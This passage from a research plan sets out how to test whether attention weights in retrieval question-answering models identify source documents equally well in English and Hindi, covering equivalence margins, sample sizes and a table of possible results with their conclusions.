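Researchers should decide in advance what would count as the same result. For example, they might set the limit at a difference of five percentage points. If attention identifies the right document about 80 per cent of the time, testing 1,000 questions per language gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points on the difference between languages, before adding the variation between seeds. With 200 questions per language, the margin is nearly 8 points, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the results are the same.

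| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Attention finds the right document equally often in both languages, with both kinds of intervention and across seeds | Its usefulness for finding sources transfers |
| It does so in English but falls towards 20 per cent in Hindi, at matched accuracy and in the monolingual models too | Its usefulness does not transfer |
| The Hindi deficit disappears with word-level scores or matched accuracy | The deficit came from the tokenizer or the model's skill |
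| Adversaries change the top document in both languages, beyond the variation between seeds, with almost no change in the answers | The doubts of 2019 transfer |
| The adversary succeeds in English and fails in Hindi, but finds the duplicate document in both | The doubts may not transfer to Hindi |
| The adversary fails in Hindi and can't find the duplicate document there either | The search was too weak to support a conclusion |

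The first and fourth results could occur together. Attention in the trained model might reliably point to the right document in both languages, even though another model could give the same answers while attending elsewhere.
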